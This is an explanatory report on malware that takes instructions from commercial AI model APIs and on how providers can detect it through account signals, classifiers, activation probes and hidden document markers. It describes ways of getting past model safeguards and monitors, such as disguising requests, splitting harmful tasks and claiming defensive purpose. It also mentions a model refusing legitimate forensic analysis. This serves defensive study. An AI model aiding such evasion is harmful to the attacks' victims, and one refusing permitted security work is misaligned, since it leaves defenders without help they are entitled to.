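# What AI model providers owe when malware takes its instructions from their APIs

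## How malware comes to take instructions from a commercial model

LLM-querying malware is malicious software that, while running on a victim's machine, sends requests to a large language model (LLM) and uses the replies to decide or build its next step. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers written requests with text, including working computer code. Most attackers do not run their own model, so their malware sends its requests over the internet to a commercial service of the kind businesses use to power chatbots and coding assistants. The company that runs the service is the provider, and it unknowingly helps direct the attack when it answers these requests.

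Security researchers first found malware that queries a large language model in a real attack in 2025, when APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used it against Ukrainian government bodies. Several more examples have become public since, most of them experiments. The model provider remains in contact with this malware during an attack, unlike a company that sells a text editor, which has no further contact with a program a criminal writes in it. The provider receives each request, can log it, and can stop answering. What it should do depends on how much of the attack it can see and whose account the malware is using.

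### From the infected machine to the provider and back

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program requests something from another. A weather app, for example, gets its forecast through a weather service's API. Providers sell access to their models through APIs as well as chat windows. A customer's program sends text, called a prompt, to a fixed internet address, called an endpoint. The model's reply comes back in a form that the program can process, and no person has to read either the prompt or the reply.

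With each request, the program also sends an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to serve and bill. The key does not identify the person or machine using it, so anyone who copies it can run the model at the owner's expense. Malware authors risk having their keys copied too, because if they hard-code a key (write it into the program itself), any researcher who obtains the file can usually find it.

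Command and control (C2) is the channel through which malware on a victim's machine receives its orders. Traditionally, the attacker sets up a server, the malware contacts it every so often, and the server replies with the next command. Defenders who learn the server's address can block it, so attackers like to send orders through services that a network is unlikely to block. Arctic Wolf, a security company, lists the chat services Discord and Telegram among the channels in use. Networks are also unlikely to block a model provider's API, since many workplaces connect to one all day, and unlike a chat service, the API can compose the command as well as deliver it.

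PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that APT28 used in Ukraine, poses as an image-generation program, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). While the victim types in descriptions of pictures, the malware sends requests in the background to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly published models. Each request contains an access token (the platform's equivalent of an API key), the name of a model, and a fixed prompt for generating Windows commands. One prompt is for commands that gather information about the computer and its network, and another is for commands that copy office documents and PDFs into a single folder. The model returns one line of commands, which the malware runs without checking. The malware then sends what it has collected to a server the attacker controls.

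Each party to this exchange sees a different part of it. The victim sees an image generator. The victim's employer, if it monitors its network, sees an encrypted connection to a well-known AI service. With the right software on the machine, it can also see which program opened the connection. Microsoft (2025) has published a search for its security customers that lists the programs on an organisation's computers that connect to OpenAI's API, and how many machines and days each was seen on. An obscure system utility on that list is worth checking, unlike a web browser.

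The provider sees the text of the request and the reply, the key and the account behind it, the time, and the network address the request came from. It does not see what kind of program sent the request or whether anything ran the reply, and the documents PROMPTSTEAL steals never pass through the provider's systems. The attacker need not be connected during the exchange. If the key is stolen, its owner sees at most a larger bill. The victim's defenders may notice the attack, but they usually cannot read the exchange.

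### Five documented families

Researchers group related malicious programs into families. Five families of LLM-querying malware are documented well enough to compare.

| Family | Date | Model | What the reply supplies | Whose API key | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Found June 2025 | Google's Gemini | A disguised rewrite of the malware's own code | Hard-coded; owner not stated | Experimental; unable to compromise a machine when found |
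| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Found June–July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen, through Hugging Face | Commands that collect system details and documents | Probably stolen | Live use by APT28 against Ukraine; no public count of victims |
| HONESTCUE | Found September 2025 | Gemini | Code that downloads and starts a further piece of malware | Not stated | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Found February 2026 | Gemini | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | Replaceable by the attacker's server; owner not stated | No confirmed victims; signs of a campaign aimed at Argentina |
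| CLOSEDQUORUM | Reported September 2026 | Up to four: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral, Gemini | A choice of the next action, by majority | Placeholders in the public version | No confirmed deployment |

PROMPTFLUX, a script for Windows, uses Gemini to disguise itself. Antivirus software recognises much malware by fixed patterns in its code, so a program that keeps changing its code is harder to catch. PROMPTFLUX periodically requests new evasive code from Gemini, and one version was meant to have its entire source rewritten every hour. Each copy needed the original API key to request the next rewrite, so Google would have received the same key from copies that looked different to antivirus software. The author also requested the model by a label that always points to its latest stable release, so that the malware would keep working when Google retired older ones. In the samples that Google Threat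 Intelligence Group examined, however, the author had switched off the self-rewriting function and capped the number of calls to Gemini, and the malware showed no ability to compromise a device or network.

PROMPTSTEAL is the only one of the five families with confirmed use in an attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails sent from compromised accounts to executive government authorities. The emails impersonated ministry officials, and an attached archive contained the malware in three variants. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links the activity to APT28 with moderate confidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the same attribution without that qualification, and calls the case its first observation of malware querying an LLM in live operations.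 Google does not say how many machines were infected, but it found newer samples with better concealment, which suggests that APT28 thought the tool worth keeping. The model's contribution was modest, because the tasks were fixed in advance and a competent programmer could have written the commands by hand. Using the model let the attacker keep the commands out of the file, where a scanner might have recognised them.

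HONESTCUE takes this division of labour further. It is a downloader, a small program whose job is to fetch a larger one. In the February 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how it obtains from Gemini the source code of its own second stage, written in the language C#. The malware compiles that code and runs it in the computer's memory, and the second stage then downloads and starts the final malware. No file of the second stage ever reaches the disk. The request itself describes a short program that downloads a file and opens it, which is something that ordinary installers and updaters do every day. Google's analysts concede that, without the context, nobody would be likely to judge the prompt malicious. They suspect a single developer or a small group of limited skill, partly because all the samples reached VirusTotal, a public service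 for scanning suspicious files, from one submitter. (Google's May 2026 report instead describes HONESTCUE as a program that has its own VBScript code disguised. That description fits PROMPTFLUX, and it is hard to square with the C# requests that the February report reproduces.)

PROMPTSPY sends the model much more information. Android malware often works by simulating taps on the screen, but a fixed script of taps fails when a phone has a different layout. According to ESET, the security company that discovered PROMPTSPY, the malware avoids this problem by sending Gemini a goal and a structured description of everything on the screen, including the text, type and position of each element. Gemini's reply specifies where to tap. The malware performs the tap through Android's accessibility functions, sends a description of the new screen, and repeats the cycle until a reply indicates success.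 In the samples that ESET studied, the goal was to pin the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps, where the user cannot easily swipe it away. A human operator can then control the phone remotely, which is the malware's main purpose.

ESET and Google describe PROMPTSPY's dependence on the model differently. ESET calls the AI component a relatively minor part of the code and describes the model and prompt as fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that a separate routine supplies the goal and adds it to the prompt, and infers that the author meant the component to handle many kinds of task. The two accounts are compatible because ESET reports what the samples did, while Google reports what their design would allow. Both found that the attacker's server can send the malware a Gemini key, and Google adds that this lets the attacker replace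 a key without reinstalling anything. ESET had not seen the malware on any of its customers' devices, but it would not rule out real infections because it had found a website that had distributed the samples and a fake bank page, apparently aimed at users in Argentina.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program asks up to four commercial models in turn what to do next, counts their replies as votes, and carries out the action with the most votes. It needs no human operator to send it commands and no command-and-control server run by the attacker. Fetterman, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, believes it is the first publicly documented Windows malware to work this way. He worked out the voting procedure from the code and did not see it run from end to end, because the public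 version contains dummy keys. Development versions show that the author inserts real keys when building a copy. Traces in the file also led Talos to the developer's posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums. If the malware were deployed, each company would see only the questions sent to its own model and the answers, not the result of the vote.

Only CLOSEDQUORUM runs all of its command and control through the provider's service. PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTSPY also use a conventional server, to receive stolen data or give an operator access. The limits of command and control are loosely drawn, however. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, classifies PROMPTSTEAL's queries as two-way communication through a web service, a form of command and control.

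The table's column on API keys is the least complete, though it may be the most important one for a provider. An attacker who opened the account is a customer breaking the rules, but if the key was stolen, as Google thinks likely for PROMPTSTEAL, the customer is a second victim and is affected by whatever the provider does to the account. The account holder may also be the target of the attack. QUIETVAULT, another program that Google observed in operations, steals developers' credentials and uses AI command-line tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more. Those requests presumably go out under the victim's own login.

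### Cases that look similar

LLM-querying malware is most often confused with malware that a person wrote with a chatbot's help. The provider may have played a part there too, but before the attack, in a conversation with a person. The finished program does not need the model, so closing the account afterwards does not stop copies already in circulation. But the conversation can reveal useful information about the attacker. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 report, an Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini to fix a script that contained the address of the group's C2 server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. LLM-querying malware normally sends the provider only the short requests that its author prepared in advance.

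Other malware uses a model that no provider hosts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it on their own hardware. The usual example is PromptLock, which ESET found in August 2025 and called the first known case of AI-driven ransomware, meaning malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Google lists it as a proof of concept that has a model write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. Because the model runs locally, providers have no account to close and no log of the requests, so they cannot stop this kind of malware. The approach is also harder for the attacker, since a capable model is a very large file and needs a more powerful machine than a typical victim's laptop.

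SesameOp is the reverse case, in which the malware used a provider's service but no model. Microsoft's incident responders found this backdoor in July 2025, in the network of an organisation where the attackers had been present for months, apparently for espionage. The program contained a hard-coded OpenAI key and used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that let developers store settings and messages for custom AI agents. The attackers used only the storage. The malware checked a description field in the account to determine whether to wait or collect a command. It fetched the command as an encrypted message, decrypted and ran it, and posted the encrypted result back to the same account for the attackers to pick up. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's review confirmed the account had used none of OpenAI's models and had made only limited API calls.

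SesameOp is therefore not LLM-querying malware, but it presents OpenAI with much the same problem because its orders passed through an OpenAI account. It also shows that a provider that only examines prompts for harmful content can miss command and control entirely. OpenAI had no prompt to examine, just encrypted data and a set of stored agents named after the encoded names of infected computers.

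Another look-alike sends no traffic to an AI company. Akamai, a network and security company, found malware whose command-and-control address ended in the path that chat models' APIs commonly use. Its analysts expected another program that has a model write its code, but then noticed that the request lacked the headers such an API requires. A defender who only glanced at the address would mistake the request for ordinary AI traffic.

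### Who counts as the provider

When malware queries Gemini through Google's own API, one company trained the model, runs it, bills for it and holds the records. PROMPTSTEAL's requests involved at least two companies. Alibaba Cloud developed and published the Qwen model, and Hugging Face operated the service that received the requests. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms that involve AI, names both as alleged developers of the system in its entry on the attack. This is of little use for working out who could have acted, though it may be a fair record of whose technology was present. The developer of an open-weight model does not see the requests that other companies' copies answer, and it cannot revoke keys it did not issue. "Provider" is best kept for the company that runs the endpoint and answers the request, as Hugging Face did in PROMPTSTEAL's case, whether or not that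 company trained the model.

Two other kinds of company can be involved, the first of which is the cloud platform. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to other developers' models alongside their general computing services. The customer then contracts with and pays the cloud company, and the model's developer may see little or none of the traffic. A criminal who breaks into a business's cloud account may also be able to run these models there. Google's February 2026 report warns that organisations with large cloud and AI resources are at risk of this kind of hijacking.

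The other is the reseller or aggregator, a service that passes many users' requests to a provider through its own accounts. Some have legitimate uses. Gateways can give a company's programmers a single address for several models, and some relays are popular with people whose governments censor the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked espionage group using such a relay to pool multiple Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and warns that these tools can hide individual users' traffic patterns from safety monitoring. Some resellers also lie about what they sell. In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which underground advertisements offered as a custom, self-hosted AI for criminals, ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini.

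When a request passes through a relay, the provider sees the relay's network address and key, and the request is mixed in with those of the relay's other users. The provider doesn't see the infected machine's address or the end user's identity, and the relay may not keep them either. The relay is a customer of the provider under the definition above, but it may be the only party able to tell one user from another. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all contact Google directly, so this problem has so far mostly involved human users of the models, but nothing technical prevents a malware author from pointing a program at a relay instead.

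### How common it is

Nobody knows how much LLM-querying malware is in use. The published counts measure different things, and most of them measure files and not attacks.

The lowest figure comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 took 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and checked how many had turned up on customers' machines. Twelve had, or 3%. The rest were mainly demonstrations, security teams' tests of their own defences, and ordinary malware with a name like "ChatGPT" on it. The twelve include a fake recipe application and ransomware probably written with AI help. Unit 42 does not describe any of them as querying a model.

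This apparent count of zero for LLM-querying malware is weak evidence. The records from customers' machines run from December 2024 to June 2025, and all five families came to light in or after June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX. Unit 42 also concludes that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it executes. That is reasonable for the samples it saw on real machines, but it does not hold for a program like PROMPTSTEAL, which has to contact a provider to work.

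Arctic Wolf's figures are much higher. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it collected 22,331 files that matched its search rules for signs of AI. About 8% (some 1,800) contained code patterns for calling a model at run time, and about 7% contained a hard-coded API key. But these files are from malware repositories, with no evidence that each one reached a victim, and Arctic Wolf calls much of the observed use relatively primitive, such as generating names or messages. Some of the code may do nothing. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), which summarises another Unit 42 study, describes what the researchers called "AI theater", a password stealer whose calls to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did not work.

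An API key in a file is also weak evidence that the file is malware. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search across a year of VirusTotal uploads that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different API keys. Most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The search also found MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware code or a means of remote access, and which may be the earliest known malware of this type. There is no evidence that anyone ever deployed it (The Hacker News, 2025).

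The way researchers look for this malware also affects what they find. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches descriptions of files for traces such as providers' endpoint addresses, the opening characters of API keys, and stored prompts. This works well when malware authors are careless, but it will tend to miss a program that hides these strings or receives its key from the attacker's server after installation, as PROMPTSPY can. The known families may therefore be less sophisticated than the unknown ones, and researchers cannot tell from the files how many unknown ones there are.

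Researchers have published evidence of one malware family in confirmed use by a state hacking group, a few prototypes, and a larger number of crude or broken attempts. Providers could add to this evidence, because their logs record requests from malware that no researcher has yet found. Google, which runs Gemini, publishes some of the most detailed reports on the subject, but its accounts of PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY do not give the number of requests that Gemini answered for any of them.

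## Recognising malware in API traffic

Requests from LLM-querying malware are hard to pick out of a provider's logs because legitimate users send many of the same ones. PROMPTSTEAL requests commands that survey a machine, which system administrators also request when they inventory an office's computers. Its request for commands that copy documents into one folder could come from someone setting up a backup.

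In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States tested how a model responds to requests of this sort. They asked Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google, for a function that lists every file in a directory and its subdirectories, and the model wrote it. It refused to write code that exploits a well-known security flaw until they described the work as defensive research. They then built a demonstration program that has a model on the victim's own machine write its malicious functions. The model readily produced code that makes a program start whenever the computer does, which a lot of legitimate software needs. Each request reached the model without any record of the earlier ones, so the model could not base a refusal on their combined purpose.

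Requests to a commercial API can be isolated from one another, because the model usually processes only what the customer's program includes in the current request. A request can also misstate its purpose. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTSPY's fixed prompt gives Gemini a harmless role and presents the job as a geometry problem about the positions of items on a screen. Legitimate software that tests phone apps can send a model much the same information.

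Reading each request more carefully would help only to a limited extent. PROMPTSTEAL's request is harmful because it comes from an infected machine without the owner's knowledge, which the text of the request does not show. Providers therefore also look at account-level signals, meaning patterns across an account's requests, such as their timing, origin and repetition.

### What an account's traffic can reveal

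The most distinctive pattern is near-identical prompts sent from many network addresses with the same API key. Malware with a stored prompt and a hard-coded key produces this pattern once it has infected several machines, since every copy sends the same text and key from a different home or office. A phone app whose developer left the key inside produces it too. For example, an app that identifies plants sends one fixed instruction, plus a photo, from thousands of phones. Such apps are common enough to show up in malware research. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a search of VirusTotal files that found 647 different keys for AI providers. About 62% were for Gemini, which Intezer traces to Android developers. The signal is also weak when there are few victims. An espionage group that infects three computers in one ministry may produce three addresses,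 or only one if the computers share a connection.

Requests at fixed intervals suggest a program with a timer. One version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to request a rewrite of its code every hour, which no person would do by hand for days. But companies also run scheduled jobs, such as a morning news summary or a check every minute that a service still works. The provider has to separate traffic by address to see the intervals, because a hundred infected machines that each send a request every hour would together produce a steady stream. A malware author can also hide the intervals by adding a random delay. PROMPTSPY doesn't need a timer, because each of its requests follows a change on the phone's screen.

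Malware also needs replies that it can process without a human reader. PROMPTSPY uses a Gemini setting that returns answers only as JSON, a standard data format, and PROMPTSTEAL's prompts ask for only a line of commands. This signal alone mostly distinguishes software from people chatting, because most business software that calls a model also uses machine-readable output. The kind of output is more informative, because accounts that receive only Windows commands are presumably much rarer than the many that receive only JSON.

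A key that nobody has ever used interactively is suspicious because developers normally try out prompts by hand before building them into a product. If a new key receives only finished prompts from its first day, its owner may have tested them elsewhere, perhaps on another account. Careful companies, however, may look the same because they use separate keys for development and the live product. A provider can allow for this by checking the whole account, but there is also evidence that how people access a model reveals little about how dangerous they are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, scoring each account's risk from 0 to 100. Attackers who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

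A sudden change of country or volume is the usual sign of a stolen key. If a dentist's booking system in Ohio has sent two hundred requests a day for a year and then sends fifty thousand from another continent, the dentist has probably lost control of the key. Smaller changes of the same kind also occur when a company launches a product abroad, moves its software to a data centre in another country or has staff who travel. A thief who makes a few short requests a day may not noticeably change the volume, and a new account that an attacker opened has no history to compare with. Malware that uses the victim's own key from the victim's own machine doesn't change the country and may not change the volume. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports an AI-integrated command-and-control framework in use by attackers, and *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports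 that the framework can fall back on victims' OpenAI keys.

Finally, a provider can look for the network infrastructure of known aggregators. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers build signals from data on this infrastructure and says this has helped Google's own disruption work. The data can show that a request came through a relay, but not whether an infected computer sent it, and many legitimate companies use similar gateway software. One such gateway, LiteLLM, is so widely used that Google's analysts treat its compromise in March 2026 as a serious exposure of customers' keys.

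A combination of signals that has no single innocent explanation tells a provider more than the number of signals does. A rule that investigated every account with four or more signals could flag the plant app, which sends near-identical prompts from many addresses, requests machine-readable output, has no person typing its prompts, and may jump in volume when a newspaper recommends it. These all result from its being a phone app, so they should not count as independent evidence. If a translation agency's account starts requesting commands for surveying Windows networks from home connections in several countries, it is worth an analyst's time, even though each of those facts is unremarkable by itself.

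Even good combinations will miss some of the most capable attackers. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk accounts often used ordinary types and numbers of techniques. The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. (The median account used 16.) It differed from those accounts in the software the group had built around Claude to carry out the stages of an attack with little human direction. Four fifths of the 832 accounts used Claude Code, a programming tool, so the study is mainly about people who misuse a model and only indirectly about malware that calls one. It still suggests that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

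### Classifiers, matching and human review

Providers judge the content of requests with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. One type is a text monitor, a second LLM that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. The monitor can hold back a reply until it has checked it, but running a second model on every exchange is slow and expensive. The alternative is a probe, a much smaller classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little to the cost.

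Probes now perform quite well in published tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that researchers at the AI company Reflection AI trained on over a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which an AI agent carried out a task for a user. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in sessions it had not seen before, while a text monitor built on the Kimi K3 model caught 72.7% under the same limit. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor for the probe, the monitored model's output slowed by 0.6%.

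These results probably overstate how well a probe would detect LLM-querying malware. The probe updates its score as a session goes on, so it can use earlier messages to interpret later ones, but a program like PROMPTSTEAL sends a short request with nothing before it. Alfano and colleagues also define techniques that attackers and defenders share, such as scanning a network, as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. That purpose is often clear from a long session but not from a single request for a list of running programs.

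Classifiers also wrongly block defenders, who work with malicious material all day. In *The story behind the intelligence*, Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and gives the example of Hugging Face. After the company suffered a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model it used refused to analyse the forensic data.

Matching prompts against known malware avoids some of these difficulties. When researchers extract a stored prompt from a captured file, the provider can search its logs for the same text. Any API key used to send it is a good lead, however harmless the request looks, because two administrators who want the same commands are unlikely to ask for them in the same words. The CAIRN toolkit from Fetterman could help providers find samples to match against. To catch reworded versions, the provider can convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and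 look for numbers close to those of the known prompt. Looser matching will also flag more real administrators. Even an exact match can be innocent, because the sender may be a security company running captured malware in a test environment or a student who pasted the prompt into a chatbot to ask what it does.

This kind of matching requires a captured sample. Without one, a provider can look for groups of related harmful requests across separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a "stateful" monitor, which does this by keeping track of earlier requests. The monitor helped, but attackers could still often get past it by splitting a harmful task into parts that each looked acceptable.

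If the automatic checks leave doubt, a provider can pass the account to a human reviewer. The reviewer can consider evidence that a classifier of single requests lacks, such as whether the customer's business exists, what the account did last month and whether a security company has just published a report on a similar program. However, human review is slow and requires someone to read customers' requests, which privacy rules and contracts may restrict.

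Anthropic and Google both say that they combine automatic and human methods. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and the work of its threat intelligence team. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. Security professionals whose riskier work could serve either attack or defence can continue it through a verification programme. The company is extending its classifiers and probes to techniques that high-risk accounts favour, and is developing signals for attacks in which the model carries out many steps by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google uses what it learns from investigations to improve both its classifiers and its models. Outsiders cannot work out a detection rate from the number of accounts a provider has banned, because they don't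 know how many similar accounts it missed. They also can't tell how many legitimate customers it flagged.

Acceptable-use policies forbid customers to use a model for crime. Neely (2026), an adviser on technology governance, argues in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that such a policy matters in practice only if the provider can recognise suspect patterns, tell them apart from legitimate security work and act in time.

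### Filters, limits and shared rules

Oesch and colleagues propose further defences for models that run on an organisation's own devices, where malware can use whatever it finds installed. A provider could adopt most of these defences too.

Their first proposal is a prompt firewall, a filter between the user and the model that blocks and reports potentially malicious requests. It would log the prompt and response with the user's identity, the time and details of the session. A commercial provider already has much of this information, subject to limits on what it may store. They also propose alerts for unusual numbers of requests to generate code, requests that resemble reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), and activity at odd hours. These alerts have the same innocent explanations as the account-level signals above.

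A second filter would check the model's replies and block code that uses tools attackers favour, such as PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. This might well have stopped a program like PROMPTSTEAL, which depended on the model for Windows commands. But it would also make the service nearly useless to Windows administrators, so a commercial provider could hardly apply it to everyone.

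In a more practical version, Oesch and colleagues suggest letting users turn off code generation if they do not need it. A provider could offer this as a setting on each key. If the translation agency switched code off, a thief who stole its key would have trouble using it for PROMPTSTEAL or HONESTCUE. The setting would not affect attackers who open their own accounts, and it might not affect PROMPTSPY, whose replies are screen positions, not code. Oesch and colleagues would also restrict a model to the tools it needs. That makes sense for an AI agent installed on a company's computers, but it has little bearing on malware that asks a remote model for text and then runs it.

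The last proposal from Oesch and colleagues is a set of shared rules for detecting abuse of LLMs. The equivalent for network attacks is Snort, a widely used program that checks traffic against rules in a standard format that many people contribute to. If one provider recognised a new malware family's prompt, it could write a rule that the others could apply the same day. However, attackers could also read public rules and reword their prompts to avoid them. All of these proposals come from a brief list at the end of a short paper, and Oesch and colleagues did not test how many attacks the proposals would catch or how many legitimate requests they would block.

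### Hidden markers in stolen documents

Researchers at New York University have tested a defence that does not require the provider to judge anyone's intentions. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, to put secret identifiers in some of their documents. If malware steals one of these marked documents, called canaries, and submits it to a model for analysis, the provider finds the identifier and can stop the request before the model reads it.

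The organisation first computes a 128-bit code for each file from a secret key and an identifier for the file, such as its location. It then hides the code in one of two ways. In the first, which Raz and colleagues call Mode A, it marks a real document with changes that a reader cannot see. It replaces some ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserts zero-width characters, and swaps some Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Each method carries the whole code, so the provider needs only one of them to survive.

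In Mode B the organisation creates a decoy document. A small language model, GPT-2, writes the text, and the code determines which of the likely words it picks at each step. Anyone with the same model and settings can recover the code from the text. The organisation then adds the zero-width characters and the swapped letters as further layers.

The provider runs a filter on incoming text, extracts anything that could be a code, and looks it up in a register of codes that organisations have supplied. It never needs a copy of the documents, and the code reveals nothing about what they contain. (Raz and colleagues also tested a version with digital signatures, in which the provider stores one public key for each organisation and no register of files.)

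In their main tests, Raz and colleagues used 100 texts for each method, with Wikipedia articles for the invisible changes and generated text for the decoys. They altered the marked texts as they might be altered on the way to a model, and counted how often they could still recover the code.

| Change to the text | Mode A: marked document | Mode B: generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and new line breaks | 100% | 99% |
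| Routine clean-up of characters and spaces | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

Raz and colleagues also ran their decoders on 100 unmarked documents, with four decoding methods and two ways of verifying the result. None of the 800 attempts produced a false match. This is as expected, because even with ten million codes in the register, the chance that a random 128-bit code matches one of them is about 3 in 10³². Checking for Mode A marks takes under a millisecond per request, and checking the wording of a decoy takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

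They then tried the system against working ransomware of the PromptLock type, which has a model write its attack scripts. They set up a virtual machine with 288 files, ten of which looked sensitive, and put markers in two of those ten. A model on the local network stood in for the commercial service, with the filter in front of it. Without the filter, the ransomware surveyed the machine, chose ten files, sent the model their contents to assess their value for extortion, encrypted them and wrote a ransom note, all in about three minutes. With the filter on, the first request that contained a marked document triggered a lockdown in which the filter rejected everything the ransomware sent. This happened after 63 seconds in the Mode A run and 113 seconds in the Mode B run, and the ransomware encrypted no files in either. The difference in time came mainly from how often the model's scripts failed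 and had to be rewritten, and had little to do with the markers.

This convincingly shows that the mechanism works, but Raz and colleagues ran each mode only once, and the mechanism depends on the ransomware picking a marked file. They gave the decoys names that would attract a thief, such as one that promised the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. Malware that chose files differently might never send a marked one. Paraphrasing also defeats both modes, although an attacker who first rewrote every stolen file with a small model would lose time, risk garbling the passwords he wants and give the victim's security software more to detect.

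A larger difficulty is that much of the known malware does not send stolen documents to a model. Raz and colleagues write that AI-powered malware cannot carry out an intelligent attack without submitting files for analysis, but PROMPTSTEAL stole documents in a real operation and sent them straight to the attacker's server, so markers would not have revealed it to Hugging Face. HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX request code and have no documents to send. The real malware closest to what Raz and colleagues describe may be VOLTA, which *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as a password stealer that uses LLMs to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. Markers might catch such malware if it submits text from a marked file.

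Although there were no false matches, a match does not prove that malware submitted the marked document. The sender may be an employee who wanted a summary, and Raz and colleagues intend the system to catch such uploads as well. A provider that treated every match as proof of malware would therefore sometimes lock out a customer over an employee's mistake. The scheme also requires providers to agree to run the filter, and it needs a way to register codes and notify owners, which Raz and colleagues leave for others to design. Malware that uses a local model avoids the filter altogether.

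### Why most alarms would be false

The rarity of malware limits the statistical signals and classifiers more than any particular weakness in the methods. Suppose a provider has 10 million active keys, 200 of them driven by malware, and runs a check that catches 90% of the malicious keys and falsely flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. Those rates would be impressive for most detectors, but the check would flag 180 malicious keys and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged keys would be malicious.

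Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged keys only, and this check keeps 80% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage (invented figures) | Malicious keys | Innocent keys | Share of keys that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keys | 200 | 9,999,800 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the first check | 180 | about 10,000 | under 2% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 144 | about 100 | 59% |

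The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all keys that malware drives. If malware drove 2,000 keys instead of 200, about 15% of the first set of flags would be correct. If it drove 20, about 0.2% would be. Since nobody knows how much LLM-querying malware is in use, a provider cannot work out in advance how many of its flags will be correct. It has to investigate a sample of them to find out.

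The second check is only this effective if it uses different evidence from the first. If the first check looks for repeated prompts from many addresses, it will flag a lot of phone apps, and a second check for machine-readable output will clear almost none of them. Human review, or a search for the prompt in captured malware, would clear most. The second check also clears some malicious keys, so the two checks together miss 56 of the 200, compared with 20 for the first check alone.

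The example also assumes an optimistic false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to allow up to 5% false alarms on harmless sessions chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. But if 5% did apply to all 10 million keys, the provider would have to investigate half a million innocent customers.

A provider that banned every key the first check flagged would cut off about 55 innocent customers for each malicious one, and some of those customers would be businesses with thousands of users of their own. Automatic bans after the second check would still cut off about 100 innocent customers. If the provider wanted 95% of its bans to be correct while catching the same 144 malicious keys, it could wrongly ban only seven or eight of 10 million keys, or fewer than one in a million. No behavioural signal described above is likely to be that accurate. An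 exact match with a distinctive prompt from captured malware might be, which makes it a much better basis for automatic action, as long as the provider makes allowance for security researchers.

For everything else, providers can realistically use an alarm only to decide whom to investigate. If a reviewer needed half an hour per key, the 10,180 keys flagged by the first check would take about 5,000 hours to review. The 244 left after the second check would take about 120 hours, or three weeks for one person.

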